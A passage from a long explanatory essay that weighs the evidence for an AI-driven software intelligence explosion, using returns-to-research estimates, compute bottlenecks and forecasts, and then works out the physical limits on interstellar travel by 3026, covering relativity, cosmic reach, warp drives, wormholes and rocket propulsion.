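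If λ − β = 0.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take a little under 8 times as long as the first. If λ − β = −0.2, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the one before, and the total time has no limit.

Chan and colleagues put the present doubling time, from software improvements alone, at about 4.5 months. Starting from there, the equation gives:

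| λ − β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.76 | 18 months | 19 months |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 26 months | 35 months |
| 0 | 1 | 45 months | no end |
| −0.2 | 1.15 | 7.6 years | no end |

Software improves a thousandfold in about two years if λ − β is 0.2, the explosive case, and in under eight years if it is −0.2, the fading case. That difference matters a great deal for keeping such systems under control, but very little for what humanity could do by the year 3026. Even in the explosive case, no real quantity reaches infinity. As Chan and colleagues note, computation has physical limits, so λ − β must eventually turn negative, and nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

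### What past research suggests

Most papers report the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, or r. If r is 2, doubling research effort eventually quadruples the level of software. An explosion requires r to be above 1.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. They used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort and compared it with improvements in software. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent range is entirely above 1 only for language models, at 1.07 to 3.21. The ranges for the other two extend down to 0.73 and 0.38.

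λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01 across the three fields, which gives the top row of the table. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with these values, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, which came largely from computer vision, and a count of language papers misses that work. So they also estimated r from growth rates at OpenAI. Since late 2022, its computing power has grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency has roughly tripled each year. If compute counts for two-thirds of the research input, these figures make r about 0.96, close enough to 1 that a small error in any of them could push it above 1.

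Other errors could make estimates of r too high or too low. Compute grew very fast over the whole period, so some of the apparent progress in software may have depended on it. The transformer, for example, gives large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in little runs. If software progress did depend on growing compute, r would be lower with compute held fixed than the record suggests. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise r.

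The published estimates are also not fully independent. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that the returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate. Davidson and Houlden then simulated the process with compute held constant in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They acknowledge that both papers draw heavily on a single set of estimates from 2024, so agreement between the two is weak evidence.

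### Limits on compute and experiments

The equation assumes that research needs only researchers. AI researchers also need chips to run experiments, and a software explosion would happen faster than anyone could build more chips. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute supplies two-thirds of the research input and doesn't grow, r falls by a factor of three, because more AI researchers raise only the remaining third. Their central estimates then drop to between 0.4 and 0.63, which is too low to sustain an explosion.

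That result depends on how easily thought can replace experiments. A common formula for combining two inputs is

speed of research = [½·L^ρ + ½·K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where L is labour, K is compute, and both equal 1 today. When ρ is negative, each input limits what the other can do. Give L an unlimited value and its term vanishes, which leaves a maximum speed of 2^(−1/ρ). Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a ρ of −0.2, for which the maximum is about 30 times today's speed. At −1 it would be only twice today's speed, and at −0.1 about a thousand times.

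Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in 2025 from changes in the relative price of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive. The answer depends on whether tests on small models show what will work on large ones. If experiments must grow in step with the biggest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. If researchers can extrapolate from small tests, as they already do for some purposes, compute limits progress less. Even if the speed-up were capped at thirtyfold, AI developers could make a year of today's progress in about twelve days, so change could still be drastic even if this objection rules out endless acceleration.

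A million AI researchers may also be unable to work productively at once. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of a leading AI scientist could not finish the job in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) adds to the growth model a limit on how much research can usefully proceed in parallel, which rises as technology improves. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if it rises slowly enough, automation speeds up growth without making it accelerate indefinitely. So a historical r above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion, though an r below 1 still rules one out when other inputs are fixed. Researchers have hardly studied how fast the limit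 rises. Trammell suggests giving ever larger teams of AI agents the same problem for the same time, and seeing when extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

Some tasks may stay slow even if AI speeds up others. Suppose training a model takes two processes that cost the same, and AI learns to do one of them at no cost. Efficiency doubles once, then stops improving until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts", and expect AI to help most where it can easily check the results. The longest training runs also take three months or more, which limits how quickly new generations of models can appear. Developers can keep improving a finished model instead, but it is unclear how much further they can take it.

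Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reply in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. Their argument depends heavily on how fast automation spreads, and Chan and colleagues admit there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

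AI could also accelerate progress through hardware, by designing better chips and running factories that make more of them. In *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates the odds that each feedback would be enough by itself to accelerate progress at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip design and 80 per cent for chip production. The more likely feedbacks are also slower, and chip production is the slowest because factories take years to build. These odds are the group's judgements, supported by qualitative arguments.

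### Thorstad's case against

The philosopher David Thorstad made the fullest sceptical case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He takes the hypothesis to be that self-improving AI would grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it far exceeded humans. He objects, among other things, that ideas get harder to find, research has bottlenecks, and physics limits computing. These are factors that the equation already includes or that economists have since tried to measure. He adds that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that Chalmers and others have supplied very little.

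The burden of proof is a good reason not to be confident in an explosion, but a weaker reason to dismiss one. Human-run research has already sustained rapid exponential growth in computing for decades, and a modest change in the equation's exponents would make that growth accelerate.

Thorstad also argues that better hardware increases intelligence only weakly. Computing power has grown exponentially, yet performance in fields such as chess and weather forecasting has improved roughly linearly. If intelligence grows linearly while its inputs grow exponentially, an explosion looks far-fetched.

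Whether steps are equal depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A player who gains 400 points every few years is improving steadily by rating and exponentially by odds. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying the capability gained from a given improvement in software by the research effort that each unit of capability adds. Stretching the capability scale raises the first quantity and lowers the second by the same factor, so the product stays the same. Thorstad's observation about chess therefore leaves the question open until someone measures how much research the extra capability produces.

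### AI research in 2026

AI now does much of the routine work in the companies that build it. According to Anthropic's own reports, cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. Anthropic also reports that AI completed 1 per cent of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August.

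AI can do these shares of the work and still speed up research only modestly. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher because AI also helps with the rest, or lower if AI took over the easiest work first. The amount of code AI writes is an even poorer guide to the speed-up, because researchers spend much of their time deciding what to try and waiting for results.

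The quality of AI systems' research also seems to be improving. In 2023 the best systems could complete AI research tasks that took an expert seconds, and they now complete tasks that take hours or days. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a project. Its 2025 models chose better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, chose better 64 per cent of the time. An automated system has also written a machine-learning paper that passed peer review, though at a conference workshop, where standards can be laxer than in the main programme. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

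Cunningham and colleagues, most of them academic economists, made the most direct attempt to put such evidence into the equation. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and they multiply three numbers:

- **Returns to research.** Training efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the inputs to research, so they set this at 1.
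- **Capability from software.** Past models suggest that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. In the units of their equation this is 6.5.
- **Research from capability.** This is how much one more point on the index adds to research effort, and almost no direct evidence exists.

Progress can accelerate by itself only if the product exceeds 1, so each point would have to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or 15 per cent. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. If its engineers really became four times as productive over that time, as they reported in a survey, each point raised their productivity by about 9 per cent. To pass the threshold, they would have had to become roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration.

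They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Programmers' estimates of their own speed may be unreliable. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, experienced programmers took longer when they used AI tools but believed the tools had saved them time. If the true gain was twofold, each point was worth about 4 per cent.

But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the tools changed greatly, and the latest points may be worth more than the first. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that its researchers find the newest models much more useful. Chan and colleagues cite the same calculation with more urgency, arguing that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio,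 pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, but also Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies supplied much of the evidence. The two papers agree about the present, but neither has good data on how quickly the gap is closing.

The current pace of AI progress doesn't show whether it will explode. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one in epidemiology, where an outbreak grows only if each case causes more than one other. The number compares the strength of the feedback from AI improving AI with how fast further progress gets harder. It can pass 1 before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be very fast while it stays below 1, for example because companies are buying more chips. Most announcements that a singularity has begun cite fast progress, which can happen whether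 the number is above or below 1.

### The spread of forecasts

Forecasters disagree widely, partly because they answer different questions. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but put the same chance of automating every occupation at 2116. The two dates should be close together, so the wording alone changed the answer by decades. In August 2025 METR asked a narrower question, whether growth in effective compute, which combines hardware and software gains, would triple its pace by 2029. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) 8 per cent. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues tentatively extend the trend in task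 length since 2024, which gives AI that can complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects more ordinary progress, with AI becoming reliable at many tasks it now often fails while the constraints on software work stay largely the same. Even if AI can do research by one of these dates, progress will explode only if the returns are high enough.

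### A century in a decade without the feedback

Technological progress in general could speed up a great deal even if λ is smaller than β. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century of progress in less than ten years if it can replace human researchers and present trends continue.

Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The number of AI systems that companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running them falls by a factor of ten and the number of chips available to run them grows 2.5-fold. If AI came to contribute as much research as all human researchers together, then on that trend it would contribute about 25 times as much as they do a year later, and total research effort would have grown about 13-fold.

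The trend in AI could weaken greatly and still be fast enough for this argument. Research effort that grows by 4 per cent a year increases about fiftyfold in a century. To fit the same increase into a decade, it would have to grow by 48 per cent a year, far less than 25-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse do expect the trend to slow, as the largest training runs reach limits on power and chip production.

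The argument is weaker where it assumes that research mainly needs thinking. To illustrate such a decade, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years, with the first people on the Moon in mid-1929. More engineers would have helped, but someone would still have had to build the factories, test the engines and work out why some failed. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, fastest in mathematics and computer science and slower wherever experiments are slow or expensive, which includes most of spaceflight.

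Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption will be slower still. After a method is invented, people have to build products around it and organisations have to change how they work. Factories got little benefit from electricity for nearly forty years, until their owners rebuilt them around the electric motor. Early figures for AI are consistent with a similar delay. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

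An AI company can put a new model to work on its own research almost immediately, so slow adoption gives little reason to doubt the feedback itself. But it is a strong reason to doubt that the rest of the world will keep pace. AI could become very good at improving AI, where it can check its results quickly, while remaining much less useful in work that is harder to test. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

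Automating research may matter less to the physical economy than automating production. In their review of economic models, Trammell and Korinek find that machines able to make more machines would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. Automated research would speed up that change but might not cause it on its own.

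## How far can anything travel in a thousand years?

Nothing can travel faster than light, however much AI speeds up research, so anything that leaves Earth now can get no further than 1,000 light-years by 3026. About ten million stars lie within that distance, a tiny fraction of those in the Galaxy, and no other galaxies do. The colonisation claim, read literally to mean that humanity will have settled every reachable galaxy by then, is therefore false unless someone finds a way round the speed of light.

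### Why light sets the limit

In Einstein's special theory of relativity, bringing a mass m to a speed v takes an energy of

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

The factor γ is close to 1 at everyday speeds but grows without limit as v approaches c, so no finite amount of energy can bring a ship to the speed of light. Experiments in particle accelerators confirm this. Protons in the Large Hadron Collider have reached about 7,000 times their energy at rest but still travelled about 3 metres a second slower than light.

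A message doesn't need mass, so the case against faster-than-light signals is different. In relativity, observers moving relative to one another disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. Suppose Earth sends a message at ten times the speed of light to a planet 10 light-years away. It arrives a year later, just as a ship passes the planet, heading away from Earth at half the speed of light. For the ship's crew, the message arrived 4.6 years before Earth sent it. If they reply at ten times the speed of light relative to the ship, the reply reaches Earth 3.2 years before the original message leaves. Faster-than-light signals would therefore either allow messages to the past or require a special state of motion, which relativity rules out and no experiment has found.

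Some things move faster than light without carrying anything. If you flick a laser across the Moon, the spot can cross it faster than light could, but nothing travels from one side to the other.

### Ten million stars

About 15,000 stars lie within 100 light-years of Earth, according to Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*. Scaling up by volume would give 15 million within 1,000 light-years. But Barlow takes the Galaxy's disc to be about 1,000 light-years thick, so the top and bottom of the larger sphere extend beyond the disc, where there are fewer stars. The part inside the disc holds about 10 million.

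| Speed | Distance in 1,000 years | Stars within that distance | Years that pass aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of c | 10 light-years | about 15 | 999.95 |
| 10% of c | 100 light-years | about 15,000 | 995 |
| 50% of c | 500 light-years | about 1.9 million | 866 |
| 99% of c | 990 light-years | about 10 million | 141 |

These are upper limits, because they leave no time for building the ship, speeding up or slowing down. The ten million stars in the sphere are one in every 10,000 to 40,000 in the Galaxy. The observable universe has roughly 5 × 10²² stars, which would make the sphere's share one in 5 million billion. Estimates of that total vary by a factor of ten or more. The Andromeda galaxy is 2,500 times as far away as light can travel in a thousand years.

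The other readings of the claim remain possible. A ship would need to travel at only 0.42 per cent of the speed of light to reach Proxima Centauri in a thousand years, and launching probes to distant galaxies by 3026 doesn't require any of them to arrive by then.

### Clocks on a fast ship

Time passes more slowly aboard a moving ship by the factor γ, which is why the last column of the table shrinks. The effect is much larger for a ship that keeps accelerating. Suppose its engines give the crew the feel of Earth's gravity until halfway, when it turns round and brakes at the same rate. If a is the acceleration and D the distance, the time on the ship's own clock, its proper time, is

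τ = (2c/a) · arcosh(1 + aD/2c²)

where arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. In years and light-years, c is 1 and a is 1.03. For a trip of 1,000 light-years the bracket comes to 516, whose arcosh is 6.94, and multiplying by 1.94 gives about 13.5 years. For large numbers arcosh behaves like a logarithm, so a trip ten times as long adds only about four and a half years.

| Trip | Years aboard | Years at home | Starting mass of a perfect rocket, as a multiple of its final mass |
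|---|---|---|---|
| Proxima Centauri, 4.2 light-years | 3.5 | 5.8 | about 38 |
| 1,000 light-years | 13.5 | 1,002 | about 1 million |
| The Galaxy's width, 100,000 light-years | 22 | 100,002 | about 11 billion |
| Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years | 29 | 2.5 million | about 7 trillion |

A crew could therefore reach Andromeda within their own lifetimes, but 2.5 million years would pass on Earth during the trip. Time dilation shortens the journey for the crew but doesn't help them meet a thousand-year deadline measured on Earth. The ship to a star 1,000 light-years away would arrive two years after that deadline.

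The last column assumes a photon rocket, which turns its fuel entirely into light and sends it out behind. No rocket can have a faster exhaust, and real engines fall far short of this ideal. On the 1,000-light-year trip, even a photon rocket's mass must fall about a thousandfold to reach top speed, and a thousandfold again to stop. A ship that arrives with a mass of 1,000 tonnes would have to leave with a billion tonnes.

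Braking also takes up much of the crew's travel time. *General formalism, classification, and demystification of the current warp-drive spacetimes* (Barzegar, Buchert and Vigneron, 2026) cites a calculation by the chemist and physicist Edwin McMillan in which a steadily accelerating ship covers 1.2 billion light-years in 21 years. The paper gives this as time on Earth, but it is time aboard the ship. McMillan's ship never slows down, and stopping would raise the figure to about 41 years. The expansion of space also matters over such distances.

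### The reachable universe

Gravity holds together the Local Group, the small collection of galaxies that includes ours and Andromeda, so the expansion of space doesn't pull it apart. In the standard model of cosmology, the expansion beyond the Local Group will eventually become exponential, with distances doubling every 12 billion years. Light that leaves now will keep moving at c, but each gap it crosses between galaxies will be longer than the last.

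Suppose distances were already doubling every 12 billion years. Measured on a map of where the galaxies are today, the ray would cover about 8.7 billion light-years in the first 12 billion years, half as much in the next 12 billion, and half as much again after that. However long it travelled, it would never get beyond a total of 17.3 billion light-years. The exact calculation adds up c/s over all future time, where s is the size of space compared with today:

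R = ∫ c dt / s(t), from now to infinity

Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that the reachable universe, which he calls the "affectable universe", has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years. This is a little less than in the simplified case because space is now expanding faster, in proportion to its size, than it eventually will. A slower craft that maintains a fixed fraction of c can cover the same fraction of that radius.

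Ord used results that the Planck satellite team published in 2015. Planck's final results, from 2018, give a radius of 16.7 billion light-years. Astronomers who measure the universe's expansion from nearby galaxies get a faster rate, about 73 km a second per million parsecs compared with Planck's 67. The faster rate would shrink the radius to about 15 billion light-years. By any of these estimates, the edge is at least 15 million times as far away as anything can travel by 3026.

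Ord estimates that the reachable universe holds around 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. These are less than 5 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe. Galaxies more than 14.4 billion light-years away are receding from us faster than light, but some are still reachable because the expansion also carries along light travelling towards them, which can sometimes catch up. Even at the speed of light, reaching half of the 20 billion galaxies would take 30 billion years, and reaching 99 per cent would take 100 billion.

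The reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year, which puts about three more galaxies out of reach. If humanity spent the whole millennium on Earth, it would lose about one part in 5 million. Ord points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the speed of the ships, or the chance of surviving to launch them, by one part in 5 billion. So cosmology gives no reason to hurry, let alone to finish within a thousand years. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 or so galaxies of the Local Group will still be within reach.

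All of this assumes that dark energy, the unexplained cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, behaves as the standard model predicts. According to Ord, if dark energy weakened enough for the acceleration to stop for good, there might be no limit to the number of galaxies a traveller could eventually reach, and if it strengthened, it could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms. In 2024 and 2025 the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps millions of galaxies, reported hints that dark energy has been weakening, though the evidence fell short of the usual standard for a discovery. Weaker or stronger dark energy would not change the thousand-light-year limit on how far anything can travel in a thousand years.

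### Settlements that home never hears from

A civilisation that spread through the reachable universe could not stay in touch with itself. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the 16.6 billion light-years that he calculates for the limit as a budget. A settlement ship that travels a distance D at a speed v, given as a fraction of c, uses up D/v of the budget, because light could have gone that far in the same time. Each message between the settlement and home then uses up another D. If n messages are to pass between them,

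D/v + nD = 16.6 billion light-years

If ships travel close to the speed of light, a settlement can get a message home within the thousand years only if it lies within half the maximum distance. That region holds an eighth of the total volume, so seven-eighths of the civilisation would be out of contact with home. The share out of contact falls to a half at 26 per cent of the speed of light and to a quarter at 10 per cent. Slower expansion leaves a larger share of the civilisation in contact, but only because the civilisation is smaller.

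Conversation is possible with nearby galaxies until the expansion of the universe cuts off contact. About 2,770 messages could pass back and forth with the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, which is 6 million light-years away, and about 70 with a supercluster 230 million light-years away.

Nothing can travel more than 1,000 light-years in a thousand years, and news of a settlement would also take time to reach Earth. Even if ships left today at nearly the speed of light, Earth could hear by 3026 only from settlements within 500 light-years. At 10 per cent of the speed of light, the limit is 91 light-years.

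### Warp drives

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, limits how fast anything can move through space but not how fast space itself can stretch. In 1994 the physicist Miguel Alcubierre used this freedom to describe a bubble that carries a ship along, with space contracting in front of it and expanding behind. He wrote the separation ds between two nearby events as

ds² = −c²dt² + (dx − v·f·dt)² + dy² + dz²

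Here v is the speed of the bubble, and f is 1 inside it and 0 far away. The ship moves with the bubble, so dx equals v·dt and the term in brackets is zero. This leaves −c²dt², the same as for a clock at rest on Earth. The crew would feel no acceleration and would age at the same rate as people on Earth, and v could have any value.

Alcubierre chose the geometry first and then used Einstein's equations to find what would produce it. The bubble's wall would need negative energy. Quantum theory allows a little of this, for example between two metal plates very close together, but *Violations of the Weak Energy Condition for Lentz Warp Drives* (2025) notes that nobody has yet described a quantum warp drive.

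Barzegar and colleagues list further problems. Michael Pfenning and Lawrence Ford applied the known quantum limits on negative energy to a faster-than-light bubble, and found that its wall would have to be almost as thin as the smallest length that has meaning in physics, and that the total negative energy would be absurdly large. Later designs need much less negative energy. Radiation would also build up at the wall of a faster-than-light bubble and probably destroy the bubble. In a computer simulation, Alcubierre's bubble collapsed even below the speed of light.

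The most serious objection to rapid colonisation is that the crew could not create or steer a faster-than-light bubble, because no signal from the ship could reach its front edge. Someone travelling slower than light would first have to prepare the route. In that case, even with unlimited negative energy, the first travellers could not reach a star 5,000 light-years away by 3026.

Since 2021 several physicists have described warp drives that they claim need no negative energy. Erik Lentz made this claim for a faster-than-light bubble in *Hyper-Fast Positive Energy Warp Drives* (2022). The claim has not held up. *Violations of the Weak Energy Condition for Lentz Warp Drives* argues that his design does need negative energy, and Barzegar and colleagues say that it doesn't solve Einstein's equations. They also object that he and others checked the energy only for one standard family of observers.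 An energy density that is positive for one observer can be negative for another moving relative to the first.

In *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes*, Le (2026) tested four designs, including Alcubierre's, against the null energy condition, which roughly requires that energy never look negative along the path of a light ray. The bubble wall violated the condition in every design. In one design, a check using only the standard observers missed about 73 per cent of the sampled violations that moving observers would find. Le also mentions a faster-than-light proposal with positive energy that existing theorems don't cover, but it depends on membranes that extend without limit.

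The more credible positive-energy designs are slower than light. *Introducing Physical Warp Drives* (Bobrick and Martire, 2021) gave a general model of them and showed that any warp drive is a coasting shell of material, so it needs an engine like any other craft. The shell in *Constant Velocity Physical Warp Drive Solution* (Fuchs, Helmerich and colleagues, 2024) has an outer radius of 20 metres and a mass of 2.4 Jupiters, which makes it several hundred thousand times as dense as an atomic nucleus. Light takes 7.6 billionths of a second longer to cross it in one direction than in the other, which distinguishes it from an ordinary heavy shell.

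Fuchs and colleagues compare their shell with other designs at 4 per cent of the speed of light, which would cover 40 light-years in a thousand years. Getting it to that speed would take as much energy as the Sun gives out in 27 million years. They don't know how to accelerate it, and call the problem one of the foremost in the field. Barzegar and colleagues argue that the shell does not solve Einstein's equations, because Fuchs and colleagues did not properly work out how its pressure balances its gravity. Even if Fuchs and colleagues are right, an ordinary ship at the same speed would arrive just as soon and need far less energy.

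### Wormholes

A wormhole is a tunnel that joins two distant places by a shorter route. Michael Morris and Kip Thorne worked out in 1988 what a traveller would need to pass through one safely. Light rays converge as they enter the tunnel and have to spread out again as they leave it. Ordinary matter only pulls rays together, so the throat, like a warp bubble, needs material that breaks the null energy condition. Without it, the tunnel pinches shut before anything can cross. Nobody has seen a wormhole or knows how to make one, and no one has shown that enough of the material could exist. A superintelligence might settle that question, but it couldn't build a wormhole if the laws of physics don't allow one.

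A wormhole wouldn't avoid the first journey either, unless one already happened to lead to the right place. Someone would have to carry one mouth to the destination, no faster than light. If the accelerating ship described earlier carried it while the other mouth stayed on Earth, clocks at the two mouths would agree when compared through the tunnel. After 13.5 years, someone on Earth could therefore step in and come out 1,000 light-years away as the ship arrived, in about the year 3028 by Earth's calendar. If the ship then brought its mouth home, the wormhole would connect two different dates on Earth. Many physicists suspect that something would destroy it before it could become a time machine.

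## What could carry a craft to another star?

Any existing craft would take at least tens of thousands of years to reach another star. Lasers could in principle push a probe of a few grams to the nearest one in about twenty years, and a fusion rocket could take a large ship there in a century or two. Engineers have tested some parts of each system, but nobody has built either.

Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, is the fastest craft now leaving the Solar System. NDTV's *New Year, New Milestone* gives its speed as about 17 km a second. EarthSky's *Celebrate as Voyager 1 reaches 1 light-day from Earth! Here’s how* reports that, by NASA's calculation, it was due to be one light-day from Earth on 18 November 2026, after 49 years of flight. Proxima Centauri is 4.24 light-years away, or about 1,550 light-days. Voyager would need some 75,000 years to get there, if it were heading that way.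 To arrive within a thousand years, a craft would have to average 1,270 km a second, 75 times Voyager's speed.

### The rocket equation

A rocket moves forward by throwing part of its own mass backwards. Each small amount of exhaust adds a little speed, and the gain is larger when the remaining rocket is lighter. Adding up all the gains gives the rocket equation:

Δv = v_e · ln(m₀/m₁), or m₀/m₁ = e^(Δv/v_e)

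Here Δv is the total change in speed, v_e is the speed of the exhaust relative to the rocket, m₀ is the starting mass, and m₁ is the mass left once the fuel is gone, including the engines and empty tanks. The fraction m₀/m₁ is called the mass ratio.

A rocket must start with 2.7 times its final mass to reach its own exhaust speed, and with 22,000 times its final mass to reach ten times that speed. Stopping at the destination with the same engine doubles the total change in speed required, which squares the ratio of starting mass to final mass.

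The best chemical engines in use burn hydrogen with oxygen, and their exhaust leaves at about 4.5 km a second. Even to reach Proxima in a thousand years without stopping there, a craft using them would need a mass ratio of about 10¹²². The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the craft would need a much faster exhaust, and better tanks or lighter materials would not help.

| Engine | Exhaust speed, km a second | Mass ratio for 10% of c | Mass ratio if it also brakes | State of the hardware |
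|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 4.5 | 10²⁹⁰⁰ | 10⁵⁸⁰⁰ | In use |
| Hydrogen heated by a reactor | 9 | 10¹⁴⁵⁰ | 10²⁹⁰⁰ | Ground tests |
| Fission fragments | 12,000 | 12 | 150 | Designs |
| Fusion | 10,000 | 20 | 400 | Laboratory fusion, no engine |
| Antimatter | about 100,000 | 1.35 | 1.8 | Billionths of a gram of fuel |

### Fission, fusion and antimatter

When a uranium nucleus splits, the two fragments fly apart at several per cent of the speed of light. In an ordinary reactor they stop inside the solid fuel and heat it. A nuclear thermal rocket uses that heat to warm hydrogen, so its exhaust can be only as hot as the reactor can get without melting. American engineers ran such rockets on test stands between 1959 and 1972 but never flew one. These rockets would be useful for trips to Mars, but they are hardly better than chemical rockets for reaching a star.

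A fission-fragment rocket, which nobody has built, would avoid the melting problem by letting the fragments escape from very thin fuel and steering them backwards with magnets. The mass ratio of 12 assumes that every nucleus splits and every fragment leaves in the right direction.

Fusion joins light nuclei and releases about four times as much energy per kilogram as fission. Only hydrogen bombs have produced large amounts of fusion energy. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who had worked on an American project to propel spacecraft with nuclear explosions, described an interstellar version in 1968. His ship would weigh 400,000 tonnes and carry 300,000 bombs, exploding them one after another behind a thick plate. It would reach about 3.3 per cent of c and pass the nearest stars after some 130 years. Hydrogen bombs work, but a 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in space, and no one has tested a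 plate that could survive 300,000 of them.

Project Daedalus, which members of the British Interplanetary Society designed in the 1970s, replaced the bombs with small pellets of deuterium and helium-3. Electron beams would ignite 250 pellets every second, and a magnetic field would direct the hot gas backwards at about 10,000 km a second. The uncrewed ship would weigh 54,000 tonnes at the start, including 50,000 tonnes of fuel and about 450 tonnes of scientific payload. Centauri Dreams' *The Problem with Speed* (2010) describes 3.8 years of acceleration to 12 per cent of c, then a 46-year cruise to Barnard's Star, 5.9 light-years away.

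Daedalus could not stop at its destination, so after fifty years of travel it would cross a planetary system as wide as Neptune's orbit in under three days, at 12 per cent of the speed of light. To brake with the same engines, it would have needed a mass ratio (starting mass divided by final mass) of about 1,300.

Its fuel is another obstacle, because the design needs about 30,000 tonnes of helium-3 and the world produces a few kilograms a year. The designers planned to extract it from Jupiter's atmosphere with floating factories. The engine is also far beyond present hardware. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of energy from a fusion pellet after its lasers put in 2.05, and later shots have done better. But the facility fills a building, fires a few times a day at most, and uses far more electrical energy to power its lasers than the pellet releases.

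Antimatter is the best fuel by weight, because it turns completely into energy when it meets ordinary matter. Protons and antiprotons produce short-lived charged particles that a magnetic nozzle could direct, with an effective exhaust speed of perhaps a third of c. A ship that arrives with a mass of 1,000 tonnes would need at least 2.5 tonnes of antimatter to reach 10 per cent of c, even if no energy were wasted. But laboratories have made only a few tens of billionths of a gram in total, and making it takes roughly a billion times as much energy as it stores. Experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, have stored a tiny cloud of antiprotons for more than a year.

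### How much energy a fast ship needs

A 1,000-tonne ship moving at 10 per cent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules. Humanity uses around 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, so the ship's kinetic energy would equal about nine months of the world's energy consumption.

A rocket needs more than that, because its exhaust also carries energy away. With the fusion engine in the table, the ship would expel 19,000 tonnes of gas at 10,000 km a second, which would take 9.5 × 10²⁰ joules. If it also had to brake, it would expel about 400,000 tonnes, using more energy than the world consumes in thirty years. The fusion fuel could supply this energy, so nobody would have to generate it on Earth, but someone would have to collect the fuel.

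### Breakthrough Starshot

A craft that leaves its engine at home avoids the rocket equation. Light carries momentum, so a laser of power P pushes on a perfect mirror with a force of

F = 2P/c

A billion watts of light reflecting off a mirror pushes it with a force of 6.7 newtons, about the weight of a 700-gram object on Earth. The mirror, or sail, therefore needs an extremely low mass.

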